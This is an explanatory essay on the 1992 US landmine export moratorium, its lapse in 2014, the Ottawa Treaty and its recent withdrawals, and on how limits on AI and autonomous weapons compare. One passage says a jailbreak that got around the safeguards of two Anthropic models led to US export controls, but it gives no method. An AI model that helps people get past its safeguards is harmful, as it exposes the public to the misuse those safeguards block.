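# The 1992 US landmine export moratorium as a precedent for unilateral AI restraint

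## What did the 1992 law forbid, and how long did the United States keep to it?

In October 1992 a US law banned the export of anti-personnel landmines, which are designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, for one year. Congress meant this export moratorium, a halt for a stated period on selling or transferring a weapon or technology abroad, as an example to other governments. Congress kept extending it, and the United States sent no anti-personnel mines abroad until late 2024. In the meantime most countries joined the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans using, stockpiling, producing or transferring these mines, but the United States did not.

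The moratorium was an act of unilateral restraint because the United States stopped exporting landmines without waiting for other countries to agree to do the same. Proposals for one country or company to hold back first on AI or autonomous weapons raise the same question of whether others will follow. Writers who compare AI with landmines mostly draw on the Ottawa Treaty, but the 1992 law was an earlier and much smaller step that one exporter took alone.

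### The text of the law

In the opening findings of the 1992 law (section 1365 of Public Law 102-484), Congress said that fighters had used landmines indiscriminately and in fast-growing numbers, mostly in insurgencies in poor countries, and that civilians, including tens of thousands of children, had become the main victims. It also found that tens of millions of unexploded mines had made whole areas of Afghanistan, Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and Angola uninhabitable. In Cambodia, more than 20,000 civilians had lost limbs, and mines were maiming another 60 people a month.

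Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, wrote the section. He traced his interest in landmines to a boy he had met in a Central American hospital in the 1980s who had lost a leg to one. To get around the Pentagon's opposition to limits on mines, Leahy attached the section to the annual defence authorisation act, which the armed forces need and presidents seldom veto. He also chose to target exports, which Congress can stop by statute without a treaty or the military's consent.

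Because presidents negotiate treaties, Congress could only urge action on them. It asked the President to seek an international agreement against the sale, transfer or export of anti-personnel mines. It also asked him to submit the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to the Senate. The United States had signed this UN treaty, whose members decide by consensus, but had not ratified it. In its last finding, Congress declared that the United States "should set an example for other countries in such negotiations" through a one-year moratorium on its own exports.

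While in force, the moratorium barred sales, the financing of sales, transfers and export licences for anti-personnel mines under the Arms Export Control Act. It also barred the use of aid under the Foreign Assistance Act to provide them. Together, these provisions stopped commercial exports, the Pentagon's own sales and military aid. The ban applied to allies too, and Congress gave the President no power to waive it. American production, stockpiling and use of the mines remained lawful, and Congress named further limits on these only as a goal to pursue through verifiable international agreements.

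The law defined a mine broadly. The definition covered munitions buried or placed by hand and those scattered by artillery or aircraft, with no exception for mines that destroy themselves after a set time. It also covered booby traps, as well as hand-placed munitions set off by remote control or a timer. On an ordinary reading, this includes the Claymore, which throws fragments in one direction when a soldier triggers it. This section of the U.S. Code still had no exemption for the Claymore in December 2023. The Ottawa Treaty is narrower on this point because it covers only devices that the victim sets off.

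### What the United States gave up

The trade was tiny, according to figures recorded by Congress. In the ten years before the law, the State Department approved ten licences for commercial exports of anti-personnel mines, worth $980,000. In the last five of those years, the Defense Department approved the sale of 13,156 mines for $841,145, or about $64 each. Averaged over their respective periods, the two totals add up to roughly $266,000 a year. More than 35 countries made landmines, and Congress said the United States was not a major exporter.

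That was true of the years just before the ban but not of earlier decades. In a late 2024 briefing, Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), said the United States exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. Its 2000 report gave a figure of 4.4 million for the same period. The later briefing does not explain the increase, which may reflect more complete export records.

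The much larger gap between either total and the figures in the law is easier to explain. Congress counted five years of Pentagon sales, while the Human Rights Watch totals cover 24 years, and it gave the value of commercial exports but not the number of mines. It also counted only sales, so its figures may leave out mines that Washington gave away as military aid. Even allowing for that, 5.6 million mines over 24 years is about 233,000 a year, nearly 90 times the Pentagon's yearly sales at the end of the period, so most of the trade had probably ended before Congress banned it.

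### From one year to twenty-two

Congress used a series of much larger bills to turn the one-year ban into a standing one, changing only the phrase that set its length. Each new period ran from the original date of 23 October 1992.

| Date of the act | Length of the ban | Ban ends in October |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | 1 year | 1993 |
| November 1993 | 4 years | 1996 |
| February and September 1996 | 8 years, after two extensions | 2000 |
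| November 1999 | 11 years | 2003 |
| January 2002 | 16 years | 2008 |
| December 2007 | 22 years | 2014 |

The Senate's 100 to 0 vote is the best-known show of support for the moratorium, but Leahy dated it inconsistently. In a 2014 speech he placed it in 1992, while a 1995 speech implies 1993. The 1995 speech is more reliable because he gave it within two years or so of the vote, and Congress was also considering an extension of the moratorium in 1993. If the vote did take place that year, the ban had already been in force for a year, and senators could see that the country had given up almost nothing.

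Later renewals attracted so little attention that Congress made a drafting error in one of them. The 1999 act amended the phrase "five-year", which was no longer in the law, so the editors of the U.S. Code applied the change to "eight-year" instead.

The Code's text of December 2023 records no renewal after 2007, so the ban ended by its own terms in October 2014. Human Rights Watch gives the same end date in a footnote, but the main text of its briefing says that the government has extended the moratorium "multiple times" and does not mention that it expired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024), a summary for members of Congress, mentions no statutory export ban. From October 2014, American restraint on exports therefore appears to have rested only on presidential policy, which a president can change by signing a new one.

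### Presidents change their minds

Presidents had been making their own landmine policy since the mid-1990s, mostly about use. In September 1994, according to Human Rights Watch, the United States became the first government to call for the world to eventually give up anti-personnel mines. Two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Clinton ended American use of persistent mines everywhere except the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Persistent mines stay live indefinitely, while non-persistent mines are designed to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Much of the later argument is about whether that makes non-persistent mines acceptable.

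Clinton later set 2006 as the date for joining the Ottawa Treaty. The George W. Bush administration dropped that goal in 2004 but promised to stop using persistent mines anywhere after 2010. In June 2014 the Obama administration said the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, even to replace expiring stocks. Later that year it barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula and promised not to help anyone elsewhere do what the treaty prohibits. A presidential policy therefore replaced the statute at about the time it lapsed, which may be why the lapse drew little comment.

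That policy lasted until January 2020, when President Trump cancelled it. The White House argued that Obama's restrictions could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage" in a war, and the Pentagon let senior commanders authorise non-persistent mines anywhere in the world. For nearly two and a half years, neither the 1992 law nor Obama's directive barred exports. Ordinary arms-export law and the limits on mine transfers in a protocol to the CCW still applied, but no exports followed. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, names the 2024 shipments to Ukraine as the only American departure from the practice of not exporting mines.

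President Biden restored most of Obama's policy in June 2022 and specified that the United States would transfer no anti-personnel mines except for the purpose of detecting, removing or destroying them. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. The halt on exports stayed in place through all of them, although the presidents disagreed about nearly everything else to do with mines. It was also the easiest part to keep, because hardly any trade was left.

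### The transfers to Ukraine

On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would give Ukraine non-persistent anti-personnel mines, and on 2 December it announced a second batch. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia was sending soldiers ahead on foot to open the way for its armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed mines to stop them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the mines "essential". Officials told Human Rights Watch that the first batch included three types. One, an artillery shell, scatters 36 mines that throw out tripwires and are supposed to destroy themselves after 4 or 48 hours, depending on the model.

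The 1992 ban covered transfers and aid as well as sales, so if it had still been in force, the administration would have needed Congress to change the law before making the shipments. Because it was no longer in force, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, could describe them as "a limited exception" to the President's own policy. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group Friends Committee on National Legislation, describes the shipments as breaking an export moratorium in place since 1992. That is correct about American practice, but the legal ban had ended about ten years earlier.

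Ukraine faced the legal problem instead, because it had ratified the Ottawa Treaty in 2005. The treaty forbids its members to acquire anti-personnel mines and does not let a country leave during a war. Officials from at least 29 countries and the European Union voiced concern about the American decision, though some politicians in the Netherlands and Sweden said they did not object.

### The military case and its critics

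The fullest recent case for mines is a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025. He argued that mines keep a defending force from being outflanked or overrun, slow attackers, and steer them to where other weapons can hit them. He said mines do this with fewer soldiers and less ammunition, which matters most to an army that expects to face a larger one. American planners' standing example has been Korea, and Austin's account of Russian infantry tactics describes the same use.

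Critics answer that either a soldier or a child can set off a mine, and that a timer doesn't change this while the mine is live. In 2023 civilians made up 84 percent of recorded landmine casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2020. American mines can have caused few of those casualties, so the figure is better evidence about mines in general than about the non-persistent ones that the Pentagon defends.

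The main evidence on self-destructing mines comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces scattered 117,634 of them over Kuwait and Iraq. Government auditors later found that the mines had failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported, according to FCNL. The reported rate was very low, so the multiple alone doesn't show how many mines failed. But with that many mines, even a one percent failure rate would leave nearly 1,200 in the ground, and clearance teams must treat each of them as live. The auditors also found that American commanders were reluctant to use the mines at all, because they feared endangering their own troops and restricting their movement. That reluctance weakens the military case for the mines more than the failure rate does, although mines help least in a fast-moving offensive like the Gulf War. Ukraine's long defensive front is closer to what Hegseth had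 in mind.

### The 2025 memorandum and after

Hegseth's memorandum largely restored the Pentagon's 2020 policy. Trump had already rescinded Biden's policy, and Hegseth ordered a review to produce a new one within 90 days and set interim rules to apply until he signed it. Under those rules, the armed forces may develop, produce, acquire and use non-persistent mines anywhere in the world. Senior regional commanders decide when to use them. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it.

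The United States had about 10.4 million anti-personnel mines in 2002 and about three million in 2022, and the remaining ones were due to become unusable by the early 2030s as their batteries expired. Obama's and Biden's rules forbade replacing them, so the country would eventually have had no working mines. Now the Pentagon is allowed to build new mines, and it will destroy old ones only if they are inoperable or unsafe.

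The Department of War commits not to transfer landmines "except as provided for under U.S. law". Before October 2014, that would have meant an almost complete export ban. Now that the statutory period is over, the only remaining limits seem to be ordinary arms export controls and the CCW protocol, which permits some transfers.

The visible American activity with landmines in 2026 has been use and testing. In March, weapons experts identified mines in Iranian images from near Shiraz as American. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. These were anti-vehicle mines, which neither the 1992 law nor the Ottawa Treaty covers, but the air-dropped system that carries them also holds anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch asked for clarification of current American policy in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). In July, *US Army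 tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army was testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. Volcano mines were among the types sent to Ukraine.

FCNL again lists the United States among the 12 countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, but does not name it among the four actively making or developing them. Abramson wrote at the start of 2026 that it was unclear whether Trump had continued the mine shipments to Ukraine that Biden began.

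## Did other countries stop exporting because the United States did?

The American law came first, and by November 1995, 31 countries, probably including the United States, had some kind of export moratorium on anti-personnel mines. But there is little evidence that the others were copying Congress. Six non-governmental organisations founded the ICBL in the same month as the law, and they were soon pressing many of the same governments. American diplomats also promoted moratoria at the United Nations, and their efforts probably did more than the example of the law. The United States mattered less to the Ottawa Treaty, which other countries finished over American objections.

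### Who followed, and what they gave up

According to *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), an article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, mine-producing countries adopted their moratoria after two meetings in the spring of 1993, a Red Cross symposium in Montreux and a conference of campaigners in London. That December Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, was urging other members to stop exporting mines. On 16 December, without taking a vote, the UN General Assembly (1993) called on all states to agree to a moratorium.

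Unlike the American law, the resolution covered only mines that "pose grave dangers to civilian populations". A government could therefore keep exporting self-destructing mines and say it was complying, and some may have done so. In September 1995 Leahy told the Senate that 28 countries had halted "all or most" of their exports (Congressional Record, 1995). About five weeks later, *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (Goose, 1995) gave a figure of 31. Stephen Goose, who ran the arms programme at Human Rights Watch, counted any form of export moratorium, and Ukraine had just announced one.

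In September 1994, the month Clinton called for the eventual elimination of the mines, Italy's foreign minister made a formal announcement to the General Assembly, which the UN Secretary-General's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* (1994) reprints as Italy's reply on export moratoria. That December, the General Assembly passed further landmine resolutions and endorsed Clinton's goal. The sponsors of a new moratorium resolution included Argentina, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States, according to the UN General Assembly's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines* (1994). All seven are among the 18 countries that Lord, in *Legal Restraints in the Use of Landmines*, names as producers of low-metal mines, which are very hard to detect. Lord also lists China, Pakistan and the former Soviet Union, but China, Pakistan and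 Russia did not sponsor the draft.

In 1995 governments began to give up more than landmine exports. By March 1996 Leahy was warning the Senate that events abroad were already overtaking American policy (Congressional Record, 1996). Congress had by then approved a one-year halt to most American use of the mines, starting in 1999.

| Date | Country | What it gave up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | Belgium | Production, export and use, by law | Goose |
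| June 1995 | Norway | Production, export and use, by decision of parliament | Congressional Record |
| September 1995 | France | Production and export; it began destroying stocks but kept the right to use mines | Goose |
| September 1995 | Austria | Use and stockpiles | Goose |
| Autumn 1995 | Ukraine | Export of all anti-personnel mines | Goose |
| Early 1996 | Canada and the Netherlands | Use | Congressional Record |

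China and Russia each had more than 100 million mines, according to a *New York Times* report that Leahy placed in the record, although Goose put the whole world's stockpile at perhaps 100 million. In 1998 the Clinton administration was still trying to draw both countries into talks on an export ban, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998). The committee favored an export ban on long-lived mines but warned of "stringent opposition" to any treaty that also stopped transfers of short-lived ones, which American law had barred from export since 1992.

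### How the Ottawa Treaty came about

The campaigners wanted a total ban and first sought one through the CCW. Its 1980 protocol on landmines limited how armies could use them but included no way to check compliance. When members met in Vienna in September 1995 to revise the protocol, Sweden proposed a ban. According to Goose, delegates spent almost no time on the proposal and argued about technical restrictions instead. Participants most often blamed China, Russia, India and Pakistan for blocking agreement on the restrictions.

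The restrictions weakened as the talks went on. Negotiators began by discussing a rule under which only one self-destructing mine in 1,000 could fail, but by the end of the conference they were discussing a rate closer to one in 20. The protocol they adopted in May 1996 allows one in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, although a back-up must deactivate nearly all of those within 120 days. Armies may still use persistent mines inside marked and monitored areas. The protocol did extend the rules to civil wars and bar transfers to governments that had not accepted them. But the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended ratifying it partly because it would have "little or no impact on the United States Armed Forces".

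Because the CCW works by consensus, the countries most attached to mines could hold back everyone else. Canada decided to work outside it. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in 14 months to sign a finished treaty. Austria supplied a draft, negotiators met in Oslo for two weeks in September 1997, and 122 countries signed the treaty that December. It came into force in March 1999.

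The United States had sponsored a UN resolution in November 1996 that urged states to negotiate a ban. It wanted to do so in the Conference on Disarmament, another UN body that works by consensus, because Russia and China would take part there. It joined the Oslo talks at the last minute and brought five demands:

- **Korea:** an exemption for the peninsula, where American plans relied on mines to slow a North Korean infantry attack before it reached Seoul.
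- **Mixed munitions:** permission to keep systems that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle mines, to stop soldiers from clearing a path for tanks.
- **Timing:** no entry into force until 60 countries had ratified, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and three-quarters of the countries that had historically made and used mines. When this failed, the Americans asked for a right to put off compliance for up to nine years.
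- **Withdrawal:** a right to leave the treaty even during a war.
- **Verification:** more detailed reporting and clearer rules for fact-finding missions.

American negotiators made modest progress only on verification, where Germany worked with them. The committee's majority blamed Canada and the campaigners for blocking an exemption for Korea, and praised the administration for refusing to sign. Other members supported the refusal reluctantly. They cited James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded a corps in Korea and called the mines' value to American forces there "minimal".

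In 1992 the United States had stopped exporting landmines without waiting for other countries, but now it demanded that a ban not take effect until Russia and China had joined. The ban would have required it to give up weapons that its war plans relied on, whereas the moratorium had stopped only a negligible export trade.

### Did the American example matter?

The best evidence for American influence comes from the UN. Congress stopped American exports, the administration then asked other governments to do the same, and the General Assembly adopted the request. According to the *New York Times*, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said in September 1995 that several countries had heeded the call. The law probably helped, because American diplomats would have had a much harder time asking for moratoria if their own country had still been selling mines.

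Leahy told the Senate in 1996 that each American step had given "hope and encouragement to other countries". But he had written the law, and his 1995 and 1996 speeches don't record any foreign government crediting it. When France announced its halt in Vienna, its minister Xavier Emmanuelli spoke of a "humanitarian catastrophe". The *New York Times* report on his speech mentions that the United States had banned exports three years earlier, but only as background added by the reporter.

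Goose lists Clinton's 1994 speech and the vote in Congress to halt American use among the campaign's successes, but does not mention the 1992 law banning exports. He argues that the Vienna conference would not have happened without the campaign, which had grown from about 60 organisations to more than 350 in a year and had national branches in about 30 countries. Goose worked for one of the ICBL's founders, so he had as much reason to credit the campaign as Leahy had to credit Congress. The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which was outside the campaign, took a similar view when it awarded the 1997 Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, for turning a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality".

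*Toward a global ban on landmines* quotes a 1993 interview in which Williams herself pointed to another cause, saying the issue gained visibility when mines got in the way of UN peacekeeping. Leahy told the Senate in 1996 that many of the countries calling for a ban were among the largest contributors of peacekeepers. By then, NATO forces in Bosnia had suffered 42 mine casualties, including seven deaths, in about three months. Such casualties gave governments with troops in mined areas a reason to act regardless of what Congress did.

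American officials also argued against broader bans. In June 1994 the Secretaries of State and Defense wrote to Leahy that a ban on American production would be "counterproductive" because it would limit negotiators' options. A year later Cyrus Vance, who led the American delegation to a UN meeting on mine clearance, said that an outright ban was impossible because most countries did not want one. Leahy complained that the Pentagon's strategy was to promote the export and use of self-destructing mines. Belgium had outlawed production and use before Vance spoke, and France halted production soon afterwards. Neither country can have been imitating the United States, which had not stopped producing mines or banned their use.

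The count of 31 countries may also exaggerate how much trade stopped. Goose estimated that about 50 countries produced mines, and a country with none to sell gives up nothing by declaring a moratorium. The sponsors of the 1994 draft included Bhutan, the Maldives and Vanuatu, which exported few or no arms. The American sacrifice was also too small to show real exporters that they could safely give up a profitable business.

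Better records could settle some of this. The UN Secretary-General's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel landmines* (1996) contains governments' own replies about their moratoria, including one that Italy submitted for the European Union and associated states. If several governments named the American law as a reason, Leahy's case would be much stronger. Cabinet papers would be stronger evidence still, since governments may publicly thank an ally for a decision they made on other grounds. Moratoria from the winter of 1992–93 would suggest American influence, because the ICBL had barely started, while moratoria that closely followed the launch of a national campaign would suggest the ICBL's influence. Export figures from before and after each announcement would show which countries had given up any exports.

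On the evidence so far, the American law made the export moratoria of 1993 to 1995 somewhat more likely, mainly by giving American diplomats something credible to promote. The evidence that it led to the treaty is much weaker. By 1996 smaller countries had gone well beyond American policy, and they secured the treaty by refusing the exceptions that the United States wanted.

### Did the ban bind only the scrupulous?

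In January 1997, Spring and Hillen (1997), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *Why A Global Ban On Land Mines Won't Work* that a ban would take a useful weapon from responsible armies, which would obey it, but not from the governments and armed groups that scattered mines among civilians. They noted that Russia, China, North Korea, Syria and Cuba had all abstained in the UN vote of November 1996. They proposed banning only mines that do not self-destruct. They also thought Canada's plan for a treaty had attracted little interest, but 122 countries signed the treaty 11 months later. They were right that the largest military powers outside Western Europe would stay away.

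Defenders of the treaty reply that it changed the behaviour of countries that never signed. Their best example is the United States. Abramson reports that it used the mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and gave more money than any other country to clear mines. Global Rift adds that other major non-signers largely avoided using them for years. Some of this restraint might have happened anyway, since few of the wars the United States fought in those years required its forces to hold a long defensive line.

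The results among members are easier to measure. By late 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two members had cleared every known minefield on their territory. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. In the mid-1990s the State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people a year, nearly four times the 6,929 casualties recorded in 2025. The comparison is rough because the first number is an estimate and the second includes only recorded cases, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

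Russia's war against Ukraine, a treaty member, is the hardest case for the treaty's defenders. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", which is very close to what Spring and Hillen predicted. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the ICBL's annual research project, names Russia and Myanmar, neither of them a treaty member, as extensive users of the mines.

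Much of the harm now falls in countries outside the treaty. Landmine Monitor recorded 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together half of the world total (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). That total was about 10 percent higher than the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024 (Landmine Monitor, 2025). In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying new mines. In Syria, casualties rose mostly because people returned home after the war to land that was already contaminated.

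Spring and Hillen were therefore right that the ban would not stop a determined non-member, but wrong to conclude that it would achieve little. Tens of millions of mines have been destroyed, and most members kept their promise for a quarter of a century, though most of them faced no imminent threat of invasion.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five members that feared an attack have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five gave formal notice between June and August. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland early in 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The remaining members recorded their "regret", a word that Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama thought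 too mild. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals and 162 afterwards, so at least one country must have joined in the meantime.

Ukraine, already at war, could not leave in the same way, so in July 2025 it said it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this in December, saying the treaty does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. The American negotiators in Oslo had this situation in mind when they asked for a right to leave during a war. If they had got it, Ukraine could have withdrawn openly. But a ban that members could leave as soon as they were attacked would protect few civilians, since armies lay mines during wars.

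The withdrawals began only about four months after the United States announced its first transfer of mines to Ukraine, and the transfers may have made leaving easier. The United States, NATO's most powerful member, had publicly defended giving these mines to a treaty member, so countries such as Poland and Finland could expect little American criticism for wanting them on their own borders.

All five governments, however, gave Russia's full-scale invasion as their reason for withdrawing. Abramson describes both the transfers and the withdrawals but does not connect them, and Russia's way of fighting is enough to explain both. Defence ministry and parliamentary records from before November 2024 would help to show whether the transfers also influenced the five governments. If the governments were already preparing to leave, the transfers can at most have sped up their withdrawal.

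The five were also not waiting for American supplies. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing their own mines after they left. In October 2026, Overton warned in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* that Finland's purchase would put civilians at risk.

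## Which limits on AI and autonomous weapons resemble the landmine moratorium?

None of the main limits on AI or autonomous weapons closely matches the 1992 landmine law. Export controls on AI have a similar legal form, but governments mostly use them to keep an advantage over rivals. The nearest matches in purpose are a UN expert's 2013 call for countries to halt work on autonomous weapons and two commitments by the AI company Anthropic. The major military powers did not act on the call. Anthropic has dropped one of its commitments and is in court over the other.

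An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A literal equivalent of the 1992 law would bar American companies from exporting such weapons to anyone, including allies, for a fixed time. None of the limits in the table does this.

| Measure | Who gives up what | For how long | Legal force | Did others follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips, from 2022 | American chipmakers lose sales to China | Open-ended | Regulation | Japan and the Netherlands restricted chip-making equipment |
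| China's controls on AI technology, October 2026 | Chinese exporters would need licences for 23 technologies | Open-ended | Draft regulation | Too early to tell |
| US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 | The Pentagon forgoes lethal autonomous weapons unless senior officials approve them | Up to ten years, then reissued | Department policy | More than 50 countries endorsed a related declaration |
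| UN expert's call for national moratoria, 2013 | Every country would stop making, transferring and using the weapons | Until an international agreement | Recommendation | Not the major military powers |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic forgoes contracts that allow two uses of its models | No fixed end | Contract terms | OpenAI said it had agreed similar limits |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic would stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind | Ended February 2026 | Company policy | Other companies published safety frameworks |
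| Proposal by OpenAI's leaders, November 2026 | Nobody, until the companies agree | Limits would change over time | Proposal | Anthropic offered to work on the measurements |

### Restraint and denial

Unilateral restraint differs from a denial control, which is an export control meant to keep a technology from chosen rivals while the exporter goes on using it. The 1992 law also left American forces free to use mines, but it stopped sales to every country, and Congress hoped that other exporters would stop too. A denial control succeeds if the chosen rivals go without the technology.

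American controls on AI chips are denial controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, while American companies went on buying the same chips in growing numbers. Nvidia and other chipmakers lost sales, but the policy's purpose was to hold back China's military and its supercomputing. Japan and the Netherlands joined that effort in 2023 by restricting exports of their own chip-making equipment. Congress never offered to reopen the landmine trade for a share of the revenue, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began considering licences for the chip case by case.

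China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

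The Chinese commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, which is closer to what Congress said about mines. But the draft would not stop anyone in China from using the technologies, and most foreign customers would keep their access. It fits the definition of denial better than restraint, although much depends on which licences officials refuse. If China was responding to US chip controls, the US example encouraged tighter competition.

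In June 2026 the Trump administration also imposed export controls on two American AI models, Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both, as Mike Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt. A jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls. As in 1992, the government stopped its own industry from supplying something it considered dangerous, but this time it was responding to a particular security problem, and the interruption was short. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November.

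### National moratoria on autonomous weapons

In an April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every country to declare a national moratorium on the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratorium would last until governments had agreed on an international framework. Like Congress in 1992, Heyns wanted countries to stop first and negotiate afterwards, but his request was far broader, because the landmine law covered only transfer among these activities. He also had no power to make any country comply.

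In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch, in a review published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in April 2013, described the directive as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. On this reading, for up to ten years the US armed forces could generally develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they were non-lethal. Senior officials could make exceptions, which is one reason Human Rights Watch still wanted a permanent ban.

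The Congressional Research Service has told Congress that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The wording of the Pentagon's directive supports that view, since it required officials to review such weapons but left them free to grant approval. Congress, by contrast, gave the President no power to waive the landmine export ban.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, soon after the ten years ran out. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The following month the United States launched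 a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Those countries followed an American lead on testing, training and legal review, but none of them had to give up a weapon.

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a different first step, in which campaigners would persuade national leaders to declare that these weapons already violate the laws of war. In the United States, the President would do this by order. Under Wallach's wider plan, a designated member of the armed forces would have to authorise each lethal attack in real time. Negotiators would allow exceptions for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming missiles. A presidential order would be unilateral and quick, but the next president could revoke it, as presidents repeatedly did with landmine policy.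 Unlike the 1992 statute, it would also accuse every other country building the weapons of breaking the law.

Wallach took his lesson about landmines from the Ottawa Treaty, which governments negotiated after the CCW had failed to ban the mines. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, published in 2020, also draws on the treaty, arguing that it was partly about human control because it bans mines that the victim sets off and permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Like a mine set off by its victim, an autonomous weapon attacks without a person deciding on that particular target. This is a good argument about what a treaty should prohibit, but it is less relevant to whether one country should stop first. The comparison with the 1992 law on that point is an inference from the moratorium's history.

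In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended. Wallach had suggested starting with limits on nuclear launch, arguing that no country should want a machine to make that decision. Such a law would resemble the landmine moratorium in giving up little military advantage, but it would limit use rather than exports.

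### The talks in Geneva

No major power has stopped first, but governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023, the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

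On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to begin negotiating an agreement by the end of the year.

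At the CCW review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in brackets to mark them as disputed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both the prohibitions and the word "negotiate" had been removed.

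The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Activists quoted by ABC News also accused both countries. The objections Løvold reports from the last night are Russian, and he describes the American role more generally, as weakening the text over several months.

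Unlike in 1993, the United States had no halt of its own to promote.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

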